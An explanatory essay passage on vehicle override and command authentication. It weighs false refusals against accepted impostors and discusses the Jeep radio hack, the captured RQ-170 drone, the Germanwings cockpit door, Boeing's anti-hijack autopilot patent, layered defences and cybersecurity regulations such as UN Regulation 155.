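| Check | Rightful commands refused | Impostors accepted | Rightful commands refused per year | Impostors accepted per year | Share of all refusals that are mistakes |
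|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.1% | 20% | 10 | 2 | 56% |
| Medium | 1% | 2% | 100 | 0.2 | 91% |
| Strict | 5% | 0.1% | 500 | 0.01 | 98% |

Switching from the loose check to the medium one stops 1.8 more impostors a year but also blocks 90 more legitimate commands. That is worthwhile if accepting an impostor's command does more than 50 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate emergency command. Switching from the medium check to the strict one is worthwhile only if it does about 2,100 times as much harm. The right check therefore depends on what the command can do. The strict check might be justified for commands that can steer cars on a motorway, but not for those that can only move a parked car forward at walking pace.

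Allowing a few retries helps the operator more than the impostor. With the medium check, an operator whose errors are independent would fail three times in a row only once in a million emergencies. An impostor would get in about 6% of the time with three tries, and 64% of the time with 50. But if the vehicle locks everybody out after three failures, an attacker can fail on purpose to keep the operator out. Errors are also rarely independent. For example, an operator with an expired password will fail every time.

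The last column of the table points to a further problem. Staff who learn that nearly every refusal is a mistake will start sharing logins or asking for a way round the check, which will raise the real false acceptance rate above the designer's figure.

The example also treats attacks like accidents, which happen more or less at random. But attackers choose when to attack, and a flaw they can exploit in one vehicle can usually be exploited in every other vehicle with the same software.

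### The Jeep that took orders through its radio

In July 2015, two security researchers took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist, who had agreed to the demonstration, was driving it. They turned off the engine while the car was moving, according to Fortune (2015). *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles to prevent hacking* (Krisher, 2015) reports that the manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, disclosed that the researchers had got in through the radio.

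Fiat Chrysler had not designed the Jeep for remote driving, but the researchers used the radio's internet connection to reach the parts of the car that control its movement. A manufacturer can thus create an override channel by accident, and nobody thinks to put a check on it because nobody is supposed to use it.

On 23 July the company blocked remote access within the mobile phone network, which required nothing from owners, according to its statement in The Truth About Cars' *FCA Recalls 1.4 Million Cars After Jeep Uconnect Hack* (2015). A day later it announced a recall of about 1.4 million US vehicles to update their software. Matthews (2015), in *Jeep Hack*, cites a report that the company acted under government pressure. In September the company recalled another 7,810 SUVs and said it knew of no injuries from this kind of attack.

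The network block protected every car at once, without waiting for each one to receive a software update. It also caused little disruption, because nobody needed to drive a Jeep remotely. A robotaxi company that did the same would cut off its own remote assistance staff.

Fiat Chrysler insisted that the cars had no defect and that the attack had required extensive technical knowledge. Yet its letter to owners, FCA's *Important Safety Recall*, states that the company had decided a safety defect existed. US recall rules prescribe that wording, so it is not much of an admission. But the letter also warns that unauthorised access could cause a crash, and that danger doesn't depend on how hard the first attack was, because others may need far less skill to repeat it.

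### The drone that may have landed in the wrong country

In December 2011, Iran announced that it had captured an RQ-170 Sentinel, a secret US surveillance drone, and showed it, apparently almost intact, on television. The United States acknowledged losing the aircraft, but the two countries disagree about the cause.

Iran claimed that its electronic warfare unit had brought the drone down. An Iranian engineer told an American newspaper that the unit had cut the drone's radio link and misled it about its position, so that it landed in Iran as if it were at its base in Afghanistan. US officials blamed a malfunction. Sceptics of Iran's account pointed out that military receivers can use encrypted satellite signals, which are much harder to imitate than civilian ones. Neither government has published flight data that would settle the matter. The drone's condition doesn't settle it either, because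 a drone that lost its link through a fault might also have come down fairly gently.

If the engineer was right, the drone's own failsafe sent it home, and the attackers only had to deceive it about where home was. They did not need to imitate the operator, so even a perfect check on commands would not have prevented the attack.

Interference can also affect drones other than the intended target. In August 2025 a drone crashed in a field in Tartu County, Estonia. The country's security service thought it was probably a Ukrainian drone bound for Russia that Russian interference had pushed off course. People living near the crash site faced a safety risk from a war between two other countries.

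Since July 2025, Europe's Galileo satellites have offered a free service that lets suitable receivers confirm that civilian navigation messages are genuine. The service doesn't prevent jamming, and older receivers can't use it. A drone can also compare its satellite position with data from its cameras, compass and speed sensors, and stop using the satellite position if they disagree. But ordinary position errors near tall buildings will sometimes trigger the same response, and a drone that then lands immediately may come down on a road.

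### The cockpit door at Germanwings

The rightful operator may also be the attacker. After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors that people in the cabin can't break down. They also needed a way in if the pilots collapsed. BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report of the French accident investigators, describes the arrangement on a Germanwings Airbus A320:

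1. A crew member in the cabin enters an emergency code on a keypad.
2. A buzzer sounds in the cockpit for 15 seconds.
3. If nobody in the cockpit reacts, the door unlocks for five seconds.
4. If a pilot moves a switch to LOCK, the door stays shut and the keypad stops working for five minutes. The pilot can renew this as often as necessary.

This veto rule lets rescuers in when the pilots are unconscious, and it keeps out a hijacker who has forced a flight attendant to reveal the code. But a pilot who means to crash the aircraft can refuse entry in the same way as one resisting a hijacker.

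On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf waited until he was alone. The times are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:30:24 | The captain leaves the cockpit |
| 09:30:53 | The co-pilot sets the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, the lowest altitude it accepts |
| 09:34:31 | The door buzzer sounds for one second |
| 09:35:32 | Somebody begins knocking on the door |
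| 09:39:30 | Violent blows on the door begin |
| 09:40:41 | An automatic warning of high ground begins |
| 09:41:06 | The aircraft hits a mountainside, and all 150 people on board die |

Investigators don't know whether anyone tried the emergency code. The one-second buzzer was most probably a routine request to enter, and the BEA could not pick out the sound of the lock switch on the recording. If the co-pilot had already selected LOCK, a later attempt at the keypad would have made no sound in the cockpit. If the code had worked when the buzzer sounded, the door would have unlocked with the aircraft still above 25,000 feet and more than six minutes left. A shorter delay would not have helped, because the co-pilot could have refused entry during a delay of any length.

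The BEA considered several ways to stop a pilot alone in the cockpit from blocking entry, including a fingerprint reader for the crew and a key that a pilot takes along when leaving. It recommended none of them, and wrote that a door "cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." It judged that an attack from the cabin was the greater threat, and that the alternatives would weaken security or add cost for little benefit. The security objection is serious, since a hijacker could take a key from a captain or force a captain's finger onto a reader.

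Three days after the crash, the European aviation safety agency recommended that at least two authorised people always be in the cockpit. A flight attendant could then open the door, and another person's presence might interrupt a suicidal pilot's narrow train of thought. But the second person may not be able to stop the pilot. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain deliberately crashed an aircraft with his co-pilot beside him, killing 44 people. The BEA also noted that the requirement might create a security risk by admitting one more person to the cockpit. German airlines dropped the rule in 2017.

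### An autopilot that pilots can't switch off

Air traffic controllers in Marseille called the Germanwings flight eleven times without an answer and had no way to fly it from the ground. Boeing had obtained a patent in 2006 for a system that could do this. It was meant to stop hijackers by disconnecting the cockpit controls and flying the aircraft to a landing automatically.

Boeing reasoned that existing protection against hijacking could fail because pilots may decide to open a locked door and attackers may overpower an armed marshal. Its anti-hijacking autopilot takes steering away from the pilots, so a hijacker gains nothing by threatening them. Flight International lists three ways to start it: pilots could press a switch, a sensor on the cockpit door could react to a blow above a set force, or an airline or government agency could send a command by radio.

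The door sensor might even have worked against the Germanwings co-pilot. The violent blows on the door began 96 seconds before impact. At its average rate of descent, the aircraft was then about 5,600 feet above the crash site, probably high enough for an automatic system to level it off.

The strongest objection is that a mistake would be irreversible. A drunk passenger who kicked the door could lock two healthy pilots out of the controls for the rest of the flight. If airlines operate 40 million flights a year and the system starts falsely once in ten million flights, this would happen to four crews a year. Most would probably land safely, as the King Air did under Autoland, but the King Air's pilots could have intervened if the landing had gone wrong.

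Pilots would also lose the remedy that saved the first Lion Air crew, who cut the power to a malfunctioning system. According to RPX's *System and method for automatically controlling a path of travel*, a published copy of the patent, the autopilot would draw on a separate power supply and bypass the power controls that people on board can reach. A device that limits the current would offer some protection against an electrical fault, but the crew couldn't reach that either.

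The radio command creates the worst security risk. Pilots can disconnect an ordinary autopilot once they notice that an impostor has tricked it, but nobody on board can take back control if an impostor, or a corrupt official with the right credentials, activates Boeing's proposed autopilot. The proposal moves final authority from the cockpit to the ground, where the person who holds it could still mean harm. It therefore makes sense only if hijackings, which are now very rare, are much more likely than false activations and attacks on the radio link combined.

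### What the defences cost

With signed commands, the operator's computer attaches a code to each command that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the vehicle checks the code before acting. The command also needs a time or serial number so that nobody can record it and send it again later. Good signatures are practically impossible to forge, so the remaining danger is an attacker who has stolen the key or holds it legitimately, as the Germanwings co-pilot would have. The main difficulty is administration, because a lost key or a wrong clock can make the vehicle reject a valid command when it is most needed.

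Requiring two people to approve a command makes it harder for a single employee or thief to do harm, but it delays help. If each of two staff is free to answer within ten seconds 95% of the time, both are free only about 90% of the time, so the share of late answers rises from 5% to about 10%. A sensible compromise is to require two people for dangerous commands and one for stopping a vehicle. But an impostor who stopped a whole fleet could block a city as thoroughly as the San Francisco blackout did, so a company should also cap how many vehicles one person can stop at once.

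**Limiting what a command can do** is the only one of these defences that works equally well against an impostor, a malicious employee and an honest operator who has made a mistake. Tesla's 16 km/h limit on remote driving is an example. Another Boeing patent, *Automated safe flight vehicle* (Jones, Wenberg and Whelan, 2013), describes an aircraft that would follow an operator's departure from its planned route only to a limited extent. On the Germanwings flight, the autopilot accepted a target altitude of 100 feet over the Alps. Software with a terrain map could have refused it, though the co-pilot could then have switched off the autopilot and dived by hand. To stop him, the limit would have had to apply to manual flying too, without an off switch, and a fault in it could then wrongly override the pilots, as MCAS did. Limits also block overrides that are justified for reasons the designer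 did not foresee.

A brake pedal or stop button inside a robotaxi still works when the mobile network is down or an attacker has taken over the company's servers. It protects the vehicle from distant attackers only if the software can't disable it. But anyone who can reach the control can use it, including a frightened passenger, a thief or a hijacker. That risk is smaller in a car, where a misused stop button affects one vehicle, than in an airliner, where Boeing had reason to want the controls out of reach.

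These defences work better together because each fails for a different reason. A robotaxi could accept an unsigned stop request from an onboard button, require a signature for remote instructions to move, and in either case stay at or below walking pace until its own sensors detect a clear path.

### What the rules require

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition of approval for new types of road vehicle. The manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it can manage cybersecurity risks from development until the last vehicle of the type is out of use. It must also assess the risks to each type, protect against them and test the protection. The approval authority then tests a vehicle itself, and must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not done enough.

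An annex lists threats that manufacturers have to consider and measures that they must take where relevant:

- Against false messages, including false satellite signals, the vehicle must verify that what it receives is authentic and unaltered.
- Systems with remote access need security controls, as do the company's servers.
- Against abuse by staff, the company must limit what each person is allowed to do.
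- Against attempts to overwhelm the vehicle with messages, there must be ways of detecting the attack and recovering from it.

After approval, the manufacturer must keep watching for attacks and report on them at least once a year. It must also deal with new threats "within a reasonable timeframe", which could mean the two days Fiat Chrysler took to block its network or the months a recall can take.

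The regulation as amended to January 2025 covers cars, lorries, buses, trailers and motorcycles with at least one electronic control unit. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, British guidance last updated in May 2026, gives a narrower list that includes quads only if they have automated driving at Level 3 or above, and neither document covers drones.

A compulsory Chinese standard, GB 44495-2024, deals more directly with remote commands. Since January 2026, it has required new types of car to verify each remote control command, refuse unauthorised ones and log who sent what and when. For drones, the main recent change is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Since September 2026, manufacturers of connected products, including drones that don't need aviation certification, have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027, they must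 also protect their products from unauthorised access. In the United States, the proposed Part 108 would require drone operators to protect their systems from unauthorised access.

Regulation 155 doesn't allow a manufacturer to weaken a driver's controls for the sake of security, because its requirements may not restrict those of other UN regulations. The driver's right to override assisted steering under Regulation 171 therefore still applies. Remote operators have no such protection. Regulation 155 doesn't limit how often a vehicle may refuse its rightful operator or how long a check may take, so a manufacturer could pass with a system as strict as the one in the last row of the table. An approval authority could fill this gap by having staff send genuine commands during a simulated emergency, including some over a poor connection and some with an expired key, and counting how many the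 vehicle refuses.
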